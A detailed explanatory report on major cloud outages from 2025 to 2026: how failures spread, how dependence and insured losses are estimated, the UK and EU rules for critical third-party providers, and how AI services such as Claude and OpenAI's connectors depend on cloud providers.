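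If operators divide the same servers into ten groups of ten and never move traffic between groups, a group fails after losing three servers, whereas the undivided pool could lose 20. Small outages therefore become more common, and a group with two servers in maintenance fails if it loses one more. But each failure stops only a tenth of the traffic. Operators have reason to let an overloaded group use its neighbours' spare capacity, but any system that allows this can also spread the overload to them.

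Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateways' capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. Another remedy is to refuse excess requests instead of passing them on. In the example, 79 servers working at their limit can handle 98.75% of the traffic, so refusing the other 1.25% would let the rest through.

Load limits are harder to set in practice. BigQuery customers in healthy zones got errors because a limit was too broad. Microsoft did not know its own threshold, which depended on the number of processor cores and the mix of traffic, and which the defect had changed in July. A server that refuses requests above its tested capacity is safe only if the test used the same hardware and kind of traffic as the real service.

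## How many organisations depend on each provider, and what outages cost

In post-incident reports, providers explain how a fault spread through their systems but seldom say how many customers it reached. Contracts are private, and a bank that buys fraud checks may not know where its vendor's supplier runs its machines. Outsiders have tried to supply the missing figures by scanning websites, monitoring online services during outages and modelling insurance claims. Their estimates are large and often differ.

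### What a web scan can count

Some of a website's suppliers are public, because a visitor's browser has to find them. Anyone can look up which DNS servers answer for a domain name. The addresses of a page's images show which content delivery network (CDN) it uses, a service such as Azure Front Door that keeps copies of the content close to visitors. The site's security certificate names the certificate authority, which vouches for the site's identity. A script can run these checks on thousands of sites. Researchers call a site critically dependent if it uses a single outside supplier for one of these services and has no alternative.

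*Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) covers the 100,000 most popular websites. These sites used 21,419 DNS providers, but almost 17% of them relied on Cloudflare alone. Ten companies served 86.4% of the sites that used a content delivery network. Comodo was the leading certificate authority, and 88% of the sites that relied on it also used Cloudflare for both DNS and content delivery, so one failure at Cloudflare would have disrupted two of the three services for those sites. Among the top 100 sites, the leading DNS providers were AWS's Route 53 and Dyn, whose failure in 2016 disrupted Netflix and Spotify.

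These figures are eight years old, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of today's shares. They also cover only direct suppliers. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) also covers the suppliers' suppliers, for the 500 most popular sites in each country studied. It found an average of 28 CDNs from each place measured, and 30.3% of these used an outside company for their own DNS. Counting these indirect dependencies added 26 websites to the number that relied on an outside DNS company. Of the certificate authorities, 17% relied on an outside DNS company and 26.3% on an outside CDN. These links added few websites, which the paper attributes to its small samples. Dependence on CDNs also varied widely between countries, even within Europe, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one country.

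A scan detects only the services a browser needs to load a page, so it misses the database behind the page, the identity system that checks permissions and the company that runs the fraud checks. The bank in Frankfurt would show up with a German address and a DNS provider, but the scan wouldn't show that it depends on systems in Virginia to change a permission. Scans can also overstate dependence, because a site with one visible CDN may have a second under contract and be able to switch within minutes. And they give a site that handles a country's card payments the same weight as a recipe site.

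### Watching services fail together

An outage reveals dependencies that a scan can't detect. Parametrix, an insurance business, monitors more than 7,000 providers of online software and computing. Its *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) reports that about 12% of them had some disruption during the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025. That was roughly a third of the number affected by the AWS outage ten days earlier, which implies an AWS figure of about 36%.

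The comparison is surprising because the Front Door fault was worldwide and the AWS fault was mostly in one region. Neither where a fault occurred nor the provider's market share would have predicted which one reached more services. Parametrix counts disruptions of any severity, though, and doesn't compare their financial costs. Its 7,000 providers aren't a random sample of the economy, so the 36% doesn't mean that a third of all businesses had trouble.

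Parametrix also saw a dependency between Microsoft's own services. For more than four hours, three management operations for Azure's SQL databases failed in four regions, in the United States, Britain and East Asia. The databases probably kept answering queries. According to Parametrix, Azure's management commands enter through Front Door, so a fault in that delivery network looked like a fault in the database's control plane. A customer who used Azure only for a database, with no public website, could have lost the ability to manage it.

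Other estimates of how many organisations the AWS outage affected are hard to reconcile with this one. According to Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, Moody's, a financial-risk company, identified more than 570 affected service providers worldwide. Parametrix's percentage implies about 2,500 providers. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones. CyberCube's figure includes the providers' customers. The other two count only providers but still differ by a factor of four, and nobody has a complete list to check the figures against.

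### What GitLab found out about itself

Customers know their own systems better than outsiders do, but an outage can surprise them too. GitLab, which stores software code and runs tools for programmers, uses Google Cloud. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) describes what happened to the company on 12 June 2025, when Google's faulty policy reached every region.

GitLab's problems began at 5:50 p.m. UTC. By 6:06 p.m. alerts were arriving faster than one a minute, and the engineer on call received more than 17. GitLab Pages, which hosts customers' websites, went down completely because it reads its files from Google's storage. Customers' automated software tests queued up, and the registry from which customers download packaged software returned errors. GitLab had spread its work over three zones and usually steered traffic away from a bad one, but it couldn't do that this time because all three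 were equally affected.

The staff then lost several of the things they would have used to manage the outage:

- **Google's support site.** It was part of the failed cloud, so GitLab could not open a support case. Staff reached Google through the chat service Slack and by email.
- **Their own measurements.** GitLab kept its monitoring data in Google's storage, and the record became patchy when engineers most needed it.
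- **Their handbook.** It contained the procedure for escalating a problem to Google, and it was offline. Staff struggled to remember the steps and GitLab's customer number.

GitLab counted the outage as over at 8:46 p.m., after 2 hours and 56 minutes.

GitLab's engineers knew where they kept their files and monitoring data, but they hadn't worked out that the same fault would take away the service, the monitoring and the instructions together. GitLab's staff concluded that they needed offline copies of critical documents and a way to contact Google that didn't run on Google's services. Both cost much less than a second cloud provider.

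At 7:05 p.m. GitLab's staff noted that Cloudflare was reporting outages too, but found their own traffic through Cloudflare was normal. One of Cloudflare's storage services relied on Google's cloud, so a Cloudflare customer with no Google contract could have lost service that day. An external scan would have listed that customer only under Cloudflare.

GitLab's review gives the cause as an incorrect change to Google's API endpoints, which was Google's first explanation but not its final one. Customers' reports often have this weakness, because a customer can say precisely what stopped and when but has to rely on the provider for the cause.

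### Are outages becoming more frequent?

After the Microsoft outage of November 2026, many press reports suggested that cloud failures were multiplying. The available counts point in different directions:

| Count | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators reporting an outage with real impact in the past three years (Uptime Institute survey) | 74% in 2020 | 50% in 2025, under half in 2026 |
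| Outages in news, social media and company statements (Uptime Institute) | 118 in 2020 | 122 in 2025 |
| Major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare (Control Plane's tracker) | 44 in 2020–2025, about 7 a year | 18 from January to 10 November 2026 |

The first two rows come mostly from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that outages per site fell for a fifth year, though the improvement is slowing. The July survey, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), shows the trend continuing, with about one outage in ten still serious or severe. Because the survey's outage question covers three years, a bad year shows up slowly in the results. The survey also covers operators of all kinds of data centre, while a handful of providers run the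 ones that matter most here.

The second count has hardly changed since 2020. Donnellan and colleagues themselves rate public reports as a poor source. Journalists and social media users now report more outages, many of them trivial, and Uptime has stopped collecting the smallest ones. The number of data centres grew fast over the same years, so a flat total is at least consistent with fewer failures per site.

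Only the tracker, run by a company called Control Plane, shows a jump. It lists 18 major incidents so far in 2026 and 62 since January 2020 (Financial Express, 2026). At that pace 2026 would end with about 21, nearly three times the yearly average for 2020 to 2025. Financial Express gives no threshold for a "major" incident, and the tracker's compilers may find recent events more easily than old ones.

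The incidents look different from those of 2025. Of the eight that Financial Express lists with the tracker's causes, seven were physical. Two were the drone strikes in the Gulf, which the tracker counts separately for the UAE and Bahrain. The others were power or cooling failures. One, related to lightning on the US west coast, lasted 22 hours and shut down equipment in two availability zones. Another, an overheating in Northern Virginia, took 21 and a half hours to repair for most customers. This seems to fit Donnellan and colleagues' remark that mechanical and electrical failures are becoming more prominent at outside suppliers. But software and configuration errors were still the most common answer in their survey. About 54% of the 59 respondents who had suffered a major outage at an outside supplier named them, and respondents could choose up to three causes.

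A tally also gives every incident the same weight. Cloudflare's February fault, which lasted about six hours, counts as much as the UAE or Bahrain entry, both of which were still open on 10 November, more than eight months after the strikes. According to the tracker, some data that customers had stored only in those regions could not be restored.

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists four failures between 20 October and 16 November. Google's London data centre lost power and Microsoft 365 went down. A router replacement then overloaded a system at the US aviation authority and grounded flights nationwide, and a hardware bug slowed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. CityNews concludes that the failures were probably separate, and chance alone could produce such a cluster. If 18 outages fall at random over 45 weeks, an average four-week period contains 1.6 of them. There is still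 about a 60% chance that at least one of the eleven four-week periods contains four or more. Two of the four failures also didn't involve a cloud provider.

The claim that clouds fail more often rests on one tracker's data for one year, which included a war. There is better evidence that each failure matters more, because more organisations now rely on the same systems. A provider could halve its number of outages and still do more harm than before if each one reached three times as many customers.

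### Why complaint counts are weak evidence

News coverage of outages usually includes a number from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Downdetector received more than 7.4 million reports of the Microsoft outage from over 70 countries and territories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. Reports peaked at about 20,000 a minute, more than 1,500 times the usual level.

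The newspaper adds that the total is not necessarily the number of people affected, and the gap is probably very large. More than 430 million people use the affected products, according to a BBC figure cited in Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026). If each complainant reported the outage once, fewer than 2% of those users would account for the total. Whether someone complains depends on whether they know the site, are awake or have already heard from a colleague that everyone's email is down. News coverage sends more people to the site, so a well-publicised outage collects more complaints than an equally bad one that gets no coverage.

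People also blame the service they can see, so a shopper whose payment fails reports the shop or the bank, not the cloud region behind it. When Cloudflare withdrew some customers' internet routes in February 2026, its customers may not have recognised it as the source of the problem, according to a ThousandEyes analysis cited in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Outages in systems that serve no public users, such as a hospital's link to its laboratory, may produce no complaints.

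Complaints are still useful for timing, because a sudden rise shows that something is wrong and roughly when it began. During Google's outage of June 2025, they peaked 15 minutes before Google posted its first notice. But comparing two outages by their complaint totals, or using complaints to count outages over the years, mostly measures how well known the site was at the time.

### How a loss model works

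Estimates of outage costs vary widely. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Haranas cites a forecast by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that an outage with high business impact costs $1.85 million an hour. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites Splunk, which also sells such software, for an average loss of $300 million a year at the world's 2,000 largest companies. At New Relic's hourly rate, that would mean 162 hours of serious outages per company each year, or nearly a week. The largest firms may lose far more per hour, but both vendors have a commercial interest in high estimates.

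Multiplying such an hourly average by the number of firms affected would overstate the total cost. For the AWS outage, 2,000 large organisations at $1.85 million an hour for 14 hours would come to about $52 billion, but most of those organisations lost one function for part of a morning.

Insurers need a more careful calculation, because one outage can produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* gives the industry's name for this, accumulation risk. Their models differ in detail, but the core is a multiplication:

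insured loss = firms affected × share of them with cover × hours beyond the waiting period × revenue per hour × share of that revenue really lost

The waiting period works like the excess on a car policy. The insurer pays nothing for the first hours of an outage. Ali gives the usual range as 8 to 12 hours, and Moody's used 10 in its model. Suppose that an outage stops 10,000 firms, that each takes $5,000 an hour and really loses 40% of it, and that 20% of the firms have cover with a 10-hour wait. The firms together lose $20 million an hour, and insurers pay $4 million for each hour after the tenth:

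| Length of outage | Loss to all firms | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $240 million | $8 million | 3% |
| 24 hours | $480 million | $56 million | 12% |
| 72 hours | $1.44 billion | $248 million | 17% |

Doubling the outage from 12 to 24 hours doubles the firms' loss but multiplies the insurers' loss by seven. Google's London outage in October 2026 lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes for most customers, so insurers would have paid nothing on these terms, although people couldn't use their bank cards and courts lost their video system.

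Sources disagree on how long Microsoft's November outage lasted. Microsoft gives 23 hours and 50 minutes, while Infobae cites an outlet that counted about 30 hours. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, gives roughly 36. *Sự cố Microsoft 365*, a Vietnamese report from Báo Mới, gives 38 hours in all, of which 18 were severe. Under an insurance policy with a 12-hour waiting period, a customer could claim for 6 hours if only the severe hours count, or 26 if all 38 do.

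Every factor in the formula is a guess of this kind. If each of four factors could plausibly vary twofold, the product would vary sixteenfold. CyberCube's estimate for the AWS outage ranges from $38 million to $581 million, about fifteenfold.

### Three outages compared

The AWS outage cost insurers little. Ali reports a mean estimated loss of $22 million for US policies, or about $12 for each of the roughly 1.84 million in Moody's database, and a 95% chance that the loss would stay under $76 million. Five sectors, including retail and business services, accounted for about 70% of the loss. Actuarial Review reports that the effects lasted up to 12 hours, so a policy with a 10-hour waiting period would cover at most two hours. The outage also began in the early morning on the US east coast, when many firms sell little. Ali expects that many of the small claims in the model will never be filed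 because they aren't worth the trouble. CyberCube's estimates run much higher, but it also thought the low end of its range more likely, partly because it expected AWS to compensate customers.

Large events are usually compared with the CrowdStrike fault of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and shops. As in the WannaCry attack, many organisations were affected because they ran the same software, but the CrowdStrike fault was an accident. Neither the update nor the failures it caused were a cloud outage.

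Estimates for the Microsoft outage of November 2026 range from almost nothing to more than the AWS upper bound:

| Outage | Estimate by | Insured loss | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | CyberCube | $400 million–1.5 billion | |
| AWS, October 2025 | Moody's | $22 million on average, 95% chance of less than $76 million | US policies only |
| AWS, October 2025 | CyberCube | $38–581 million | Low end likelier |
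| Microsoft, November 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300–500 million | Made before the outage had ended |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | CyberCube | Possibly under $100 million | Cautious ceiling of $350 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Kovrr | Up to $700 million | Preliminary |

Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, published first and warned that its figure could change with the length of the outage. The later CyberCube estimate is lower for reasons that Báo Mới sets out. Many policies don't cover an accidental failure at a supplier, companies quickly moved to other ways of communicating, and nobody lost data. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re also called the effect on the market minimal. I would give more weight to the later estimate, since

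 it came after the outage had ended.

CyberCube is the only company here with an estimate for all three events, so its figures allow the fairest comparison. It estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers several times as much as the Microsoft outage, although Microsoft's products have hundreds of millions of users and CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million machines. The losses depended more on what stopped working than on how many people were affected. An airline can document the revenue it loses when an aircraft is grounded, while an office without email still has phones and other chat services and gets much of its work done a day late. Jon Laux of CyberCube explained the low Microsoft figure in a similar way, saying that some layers of a company's technology are far more critical than others.

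A longer outage could reverse the ranking. Morningstar DBRS thought the Microsoft outage might match or exceed the CrowdStrike one if it lasted several days, according to *DBRS Morningstar* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The worked example is consistent with this, since the insured loss rises 31-fold between 12 and 72 hours while the total loss rises sixfold. Real losses would probably differ from both estimates. Policy limits cap the insured loss and firms find workarounds after the first day, but some harms begin only after a few days, when a shop runs out of stock or a firm can't pay its staff. No hyperscale provider has yet had a worldwide outage lasting several days, so nobody can check a model against one. Business Today cites Deloitte India on the same difficulty, a shortage of past claims and consistent incident reports.

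### What the insured figure leaves out

finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026) reports that the Cologne consultancy Meyerthole Siems Kohlruss expects insurers to pay little for the Microsoft outage, while the worldwide economic damage could reach several billion dollars. Many companies have no cyber policy. In Donnellan and colleagues' resiliency survey, 18% of organisations had insurance against outages at cloud providers.

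Organisations with a policy may find that it doesn't apply. Bracewell explains that older policies cover only security failures, which excludes outages caused by a bug. Experts disagree about how common this is. The Cologne consultancy says that many contracts cover only malicious attacks, while Tom Dryden of the insurance broker McGill and Partners told Business Insurance that competition had made it usual for policies to cover accidental failures at big technology suppliers. They may be describing different markets. Marsh Re puts the waiting period before cover begins at four hours for small companies and 12 or more for large ones.

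A company must then prove what it lost. Andrea DeField, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, asks whether firms lost revenue or merely received it later. A shop that sells through promotional emails might be able to show lost sales. A law firm that missed a filing deadline may have lost no income yet, but its client could sue. Microsoft's customers can also ask for service credits, which reduce their bill for the service but aren't based on their losses from the outage.

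More seriously, the formula leaves out harm to people who rely on public services. A trial in Manchester stopped for a time on 13 November. The court earns no revenue from trials, so the formula puts the loss at zero, but the defendant, witnesses and jury all lost part of a day. British police forces couldn't receive crime reports online and asked people with urgent matters to phone the emergency services. Some people will have phoned and others will have given up, and the formula counts neither. The National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions could be late because the health service's email was down. A patient could go a night without medicine even if the pharmacy dispensed it the next day and lost no revenue.

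In other cases the insured loss overstates the harm to society. If one coffee chain's app fails and its customers buy from the café next door, the chain loses sales and may have an insurance claim, but the café gains most of those sales.

That offset depends on the café's systems still working. When many suppliers fail together, customers may have nowhere else to go, in which case they lose out as well as the firms. The loss formula leaves this out because insurers pay each firm separately, whether or not its competitors are also down.

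## What financial and competition authorities found and now require

Insurers can only estimate which companies depend on AWS, but financial regulators can make banks name their suppliers, and competition authorities can compel companies to hand over contracts, prices and internal documents. Inquiries by these authorities are the best evidence on how hard it is to leave a provider. They have revealed less about how outages spread, partly because regulators leave much of what they collect unpublished.

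### Why so few customers switch

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, studied competition between cloud providers. According to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*, it raised concerns about the behaviour of AWS and Microsoft, and the case then went to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In its final decision of July 2025, the CMA's inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft each took 30–40% of British customers' spending on IaaS, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

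A low switching rate does not prove that customers are trapped, because satisfied customers also stay. The inquiry therefore looked at what leaving involves. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. Their services also differ technically, so a bank that built its payment app around one provider's database would have to rewrite parts of the app to use another's. The inquiry also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds than on Azure.

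Microsoft replied that the market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and objected that the recommendations left out Google. AWS called the proposed action unwarranted and said it would undermine investment. They have a point about competition, since AWS's worldwide share has fallen as smaller sellers have grown. In early 2024, the big three had also stopped charging egress fees to customers who leave entirely. But that change does little for a bank that stays with one provider and copies its data to another every day, as a working backup would require.

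The inquiry group ordered no changes but recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules of conduct for each company. The CMA was still considering this in March 2026, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Verdict also cites a survey for the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, in which 71.2% of UK cloud providers called action urgent or extremely urgent. Many of these providers compete with AWS and Microsoft, so the survey is weak evidence of harm to customers.

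Cheaper switching would make backups more affordable over time, but it would not help during an outage, because a bank can't rewrite its app in a few hours.

### The UK's critical third parties

Financial regulators have a different concern, that many firms could fail together. For years they could discipline a bank that managed its suppliers badly, but they couldn't supervise the suppliers. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) explains that this was not enough because the whole system may not be resilient even if every firm is, and because a supplier's interests may differ from those of its customers.

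Parliament therefore added a chapter to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in 2023. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It has to consider how much essential activities rely on the services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. Before deciding, it must consult the regulators and let the supplier respond.

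Three regulators share the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets and the treatment of customers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers, and the Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, oversees payment systems and clearing houses. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes how they choose which suppliers to recommend as critical third parties. They consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, and whether a failure could spread through the services those firms buy. In their view, concentration does not automatically create a systemic risk.

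The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four companies, designated from 13 July 2026. They are the regional subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft that serve British customers, and Oracle's UK company. Oracle sells far less cloud computing than the other three, which is consistent with a test based on dependence rather than market share. The announcement doesn't give figures for how many banks use each company or say which services the regulators consider systemic, so outsiders can't check the data behind this official judgement.

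The Treasury made the designations almost three years after it gained the power to do so, although the regulators' rules for designated suppliers took effect only in January 2025. After the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted Lloyds and the UK tax office, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the Treasury why it had not designated AWS. In January 2026 the committee urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies before the year was out, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The Treasury met that deadline for the cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations and said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms.

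### What a designated provider has to do

The three regulators issued matching rules. The version in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) applies mostly to systemic services, whose failure could threaten the financial system. For each one, the provider must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and regularly test whether it could stay within that level in a "severe but plausible" event. It must also have arrangements for ending the service in an orderly way and returning customers' data.

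Some duties applied from the day of designation, while others allow time to prepare:

| Duty | Deadline | Position on 20 October 2026, the day of the London outage |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the regulators and affected firms | As soon as is practicable | In force |
| Assess, test and approve changes before making them | None stated | In force |
| Submit an interim self-assessment | 3 months after designation | Due a week earlier |
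| Map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service | 12 months after designation | Due July 2027 |
| Write a playbook for handling incidents | 12 months after designation | Due July 2027 |
| Rehearse the playbook with a sample of customers | 12 months after designation, then at least every two years | Due July 2027 |

A first incident report must give the time of detection, the services and places affected, and the expected recovery time. Regulators also receive the names of the affected firms, which would replace much of the guesswork in outside estimates, at least for finance. A final report must give the causes, the planned repairs and the chance of a repeat.

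The regulators can also ask for data on near misses too small to report, which could supply the count of stopped faults that the providers don't publish. A regulator would judge Microsoft's protection system very differently if it caught 50 faulty settings for every one it let through than if it caught two.

These rules don't reach the whole supply chain. A provider must map its own suppliers, but the bank that buys fraud checks could still depend on a cloud region through a company that neither it nor the provider has mapped. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) addresses this from the banks' side with standard reports on incidents and important suppliers. The regulator expects the reports to help it find critical points of failure and further companies to recommend for designation, but they will leave out any dependency the banks don't know about.

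### The London outage of October 2026

Google's London data centre lost power 14 weeks after the first designations. ITPro reported that the FCA and PRA asked Google for more information. Google's designation gave them a legal right to it.

This information could show whether Revolut had kept something essential in one zone, or had prepared correctly and was hit by one of Google's faults. The regulators can question both companies, but they might not publish the answer, since the rules require reports only to them and to the affected financial firms. The courts in England and Wales, which lost their video system the same morning, have no right to a report under these rules.

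Google's delay of more than two and a half hours in posting a public notice is not itself a breach, because providers must tell only regulators and affected firms, which they can do privately. The rules don't set a limit in hours. In 2023 the regulators proposed that providers notify customers and regulators immediately, according to Tech Monitor's *More oversight needed for the banking sector’s cloud arrangements, say UK regulators*, but the final wording is "as soon as is practicable". A provider has to report only what it knows at the time, so not having found the cause doesn't justify waiting.

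UK and EU authorities have signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical third parties, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. ING Germany had login problems on the day of the Google outage, which it attributed to a technical issue without naming Google, according to The Business Times' *Google Cloud services down in UK*. If the outage and the login problems were connected, EU supervisors also had an interest in the London building.

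### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts most of its duties on financial firms. If a bank relies on a technology supplier for an important function, it must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, and the contract must allow a transition period. Banks must test important systems every year. Larger banks that supervisors select must also let specialists attack their live systems, in most cases at least once every three years.

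A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. This deadline is firmer than the UK sets for cloud providers, but it applies to the bank rather than the provider. A bank hit by a cloud outage may therefore have to file its first report before the provider has explained the outage.

DORA also puts suppliers under direct oversight. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 of them in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also lists Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, so the list also covers market data and telecoms.

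One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect sites and impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries. It can also recommend changes, but it can't force a supplier to make them. If the supplier declines, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell their own banks to suspend or end the service. The authorities don't routinely publish their recommendations, so outsiders can't easily tell what the first year of oversight has changed.

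### The United States

The closest American findings are in a US Treasury report on banks' use of the cloud, published in February 2023. According to Tech Monitor, the report warned that banks without enough technical knowledge of their own could be exposed to large data breaches. Danielsson and Macrae raise a similar concern about the loss of in-house staff. The Treasury report did not create new duties. A law from the 1960s lets American bank regulators examine companies that provide services to banks, but the regulators have no equivalent of the UK and EU lists.

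AWS runs the control planes of its identity and DNS services in Virginia, so a failure there can affect customers outside the United States. The UK rules cover a provider's services wherever it carries them out, but regulators can enforce them only against the designated company, which for AWS is a European subsidiary. Regulators can demand information from the rest of the group, so they could ask the American parent why a change in Virginia affected Lloyds, but they would have to seek a repair through the subsidiary.

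### Would the rules have shortened the outages?

Exit plans would have made little difference in most of these outages. Moving a bank's systems to another provider usually takes months, and the longest of the software and power outages, at Microsoft 365, lasted just under 24 hours. Exit plans are meant for a bankruptcy, a legal dispute or a provider that keeps getting worse. The drone strikes in the Gulf are the exception, because a rehearsed plan and a recent copy of their data elsewhere would have saved customers there days of work and prevented some data loss.

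Faster incident reports would have given customers time to switch to a backup, or at least to stop searching for a fault in their own systems. They would not have sped up repairs, since the providers' engineers usually knew about the trouble within minutes. In London, though, an early warning could have sent more customers at once to the two healthy zones, which were already short of capacity.

The rules on testing and changes look more useful, especially for recovery. The October 2025 AWS outage continued for nearly twelve hours after AWS restored the DNS records. If a rehearsed restart had halved that time, the outage would have lasted about eight and a half hours instead of more than fourteen. At Azure Front Door, a full restart test might have exposed the defect that made machines discard their prepared settings. Load tests on newer machines might have exposed the defect in Microsoft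 365's gateways.

However, a provider could follow these rules and still have the same outage. Google released its faulty code region by region, and Front Door's bad settings passed every check. The provider also proposes its own test scenarios, and few people would have chosen a cable failure on one electricity feed while a breaker was open on the other. A regulator can make the tests more likely to catch such failures by asking for scenarios based on other companies' outages, which a single provider has less reason to study.

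Neither the UK nor the EU requires banks to use several providers, though DORA allows it as a strategy and makes firms assess the risk of depending on one supplier. A mandate would not have shortened any provider's outage, but it could have shortened the interruption for a bank's customers if the second system was already running and didn't share the fault. After the London outage, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and would gain from such a rule, told ITPro that true resilience requires using several clouds. Jon Lucas of Hyve Managed Hosting said in the same article that firms must also be able to move their applications and data. The CMA's findings on switching costs therefore bear on reliability too.

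### Ordering a provider to isolate a fault

On paper, the UK regulators already have a strong emergency power. Under the 2000 Act, any of the three can direct a designated provider to do, or refrain from doing, "anything specified in the direction", with immediate effect if the regulator reasonably considers this necessary. That seems broad enough to cover an order to cut off a failing region or stop a rollout. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a provider that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages. This matters because isolating a fault usually means cutting off some customers whose service still works. The EU's overseers have no comparable power.

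Using this power during an outage would be difficult. The regulator must give written reasons, consult the other two and know what to isolate. In November 2026 Microsoft's own engineers took three hours to realise that too many servers were missing. A direction can't create a boundary that the provider never built, and nobody could have written one in time to stop Google's faulty policy. The power would be more useful before an outage, for example to make a provider slow its worldwide configuration changes.

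The regulators' penalties are weaker than their power to give orders. The regulators can publicly censure a provider. They can also restrict or ban its business with financial firms, but only if they are satisfied that this won't threaten financial stability. The Treasury designates a provider because losing its services could threaten that stability, so a complete ban is hard to imagine. A ban on signing new customers is more realistic. The chapter does not provide for fines, and it excludes the Act's usual route for claiming damages when a company breaks a regulator's rules.

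The powers in this regime also depend on a risk to finance. On 20 October, the financial regulators could have ordered Google to act to protect card payments, but not to protect the courts. A UK government policy paper describes plans, under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for regulators to designate critical suppliers in other sectors, inspect them and fine them if they break cyber security requirements.

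## AI services and AI agents in the outage record

AI developers are also suppliers that many organisations share, though none of the UK's first four critical third parties is an independent AI developer. Suppose the bank adds an assistant to its payment app to answer customers' questions. The app sends each question to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs its own model, at least partly on other companies' machines, and returns an answer.

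Many other firms send requests to the same model, so the developer is in the same position as the identity-verification company in the fraud-check example. If its systems or the cloud they run on fail, all those firms lose their assistants at once. The bank may also depend on the model twice, since its payment-fraud vendor could be using it too.

### Where the models run

Customers can get Anthropic's Claude models from several providers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) lists the company's own programming interface (API) and the AI services of AWS and Google Cloud. Anthropic ran the models on chips from AWS, Nvidia and Google. By June 2026 customers could also get the models from Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). A customer with access through two of these providers can keep working if one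 fails. But they all sell the same model, so a defect in it, or an order to withdraw it, would affect every provider.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. It runs them in many Azure regions and lets customers choose whether their requests can go anywhere in the world, stay within an area such as the EU, or stay in a single region. OpenAI's own products don't depend on Azure alone. ChatGPT was among the services that failed during the AWS outage of October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, which doesn't explain what ChatGPT needed from AWS. OpenAI may have been running its own servers there, or relying on a supplier that used AWS.

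Google owns the Gemini models and sells them through its own cloud. A bank that runs its app on Google Cloud and uses Gemini for its assistant has one supplier for both. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a Gemini outage.

These descriptions leave out how each developer divides its traffic among providers, so outsiders can't estimate how many Claude users would lose service if AWS's Virginia region failed, or whether the remaining providers would have the capacity to serve them.

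### When AI services fail

Some AI failures begin with a service that the model uses. OpenAI and Anthropic offer connectors that let an assistant search a user's Microsoft 365 email and calendar. During Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, OpenAI's status page recorded elevated errors for its connector, and many requests to Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools failed, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The outage also caused some features of Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, to fail. Press lists of affected companies often include OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the damage sound larger than it was. Claude could presumably still summarize a contract that a user pasted in, but it might not have been able to find the contract in an inbox.

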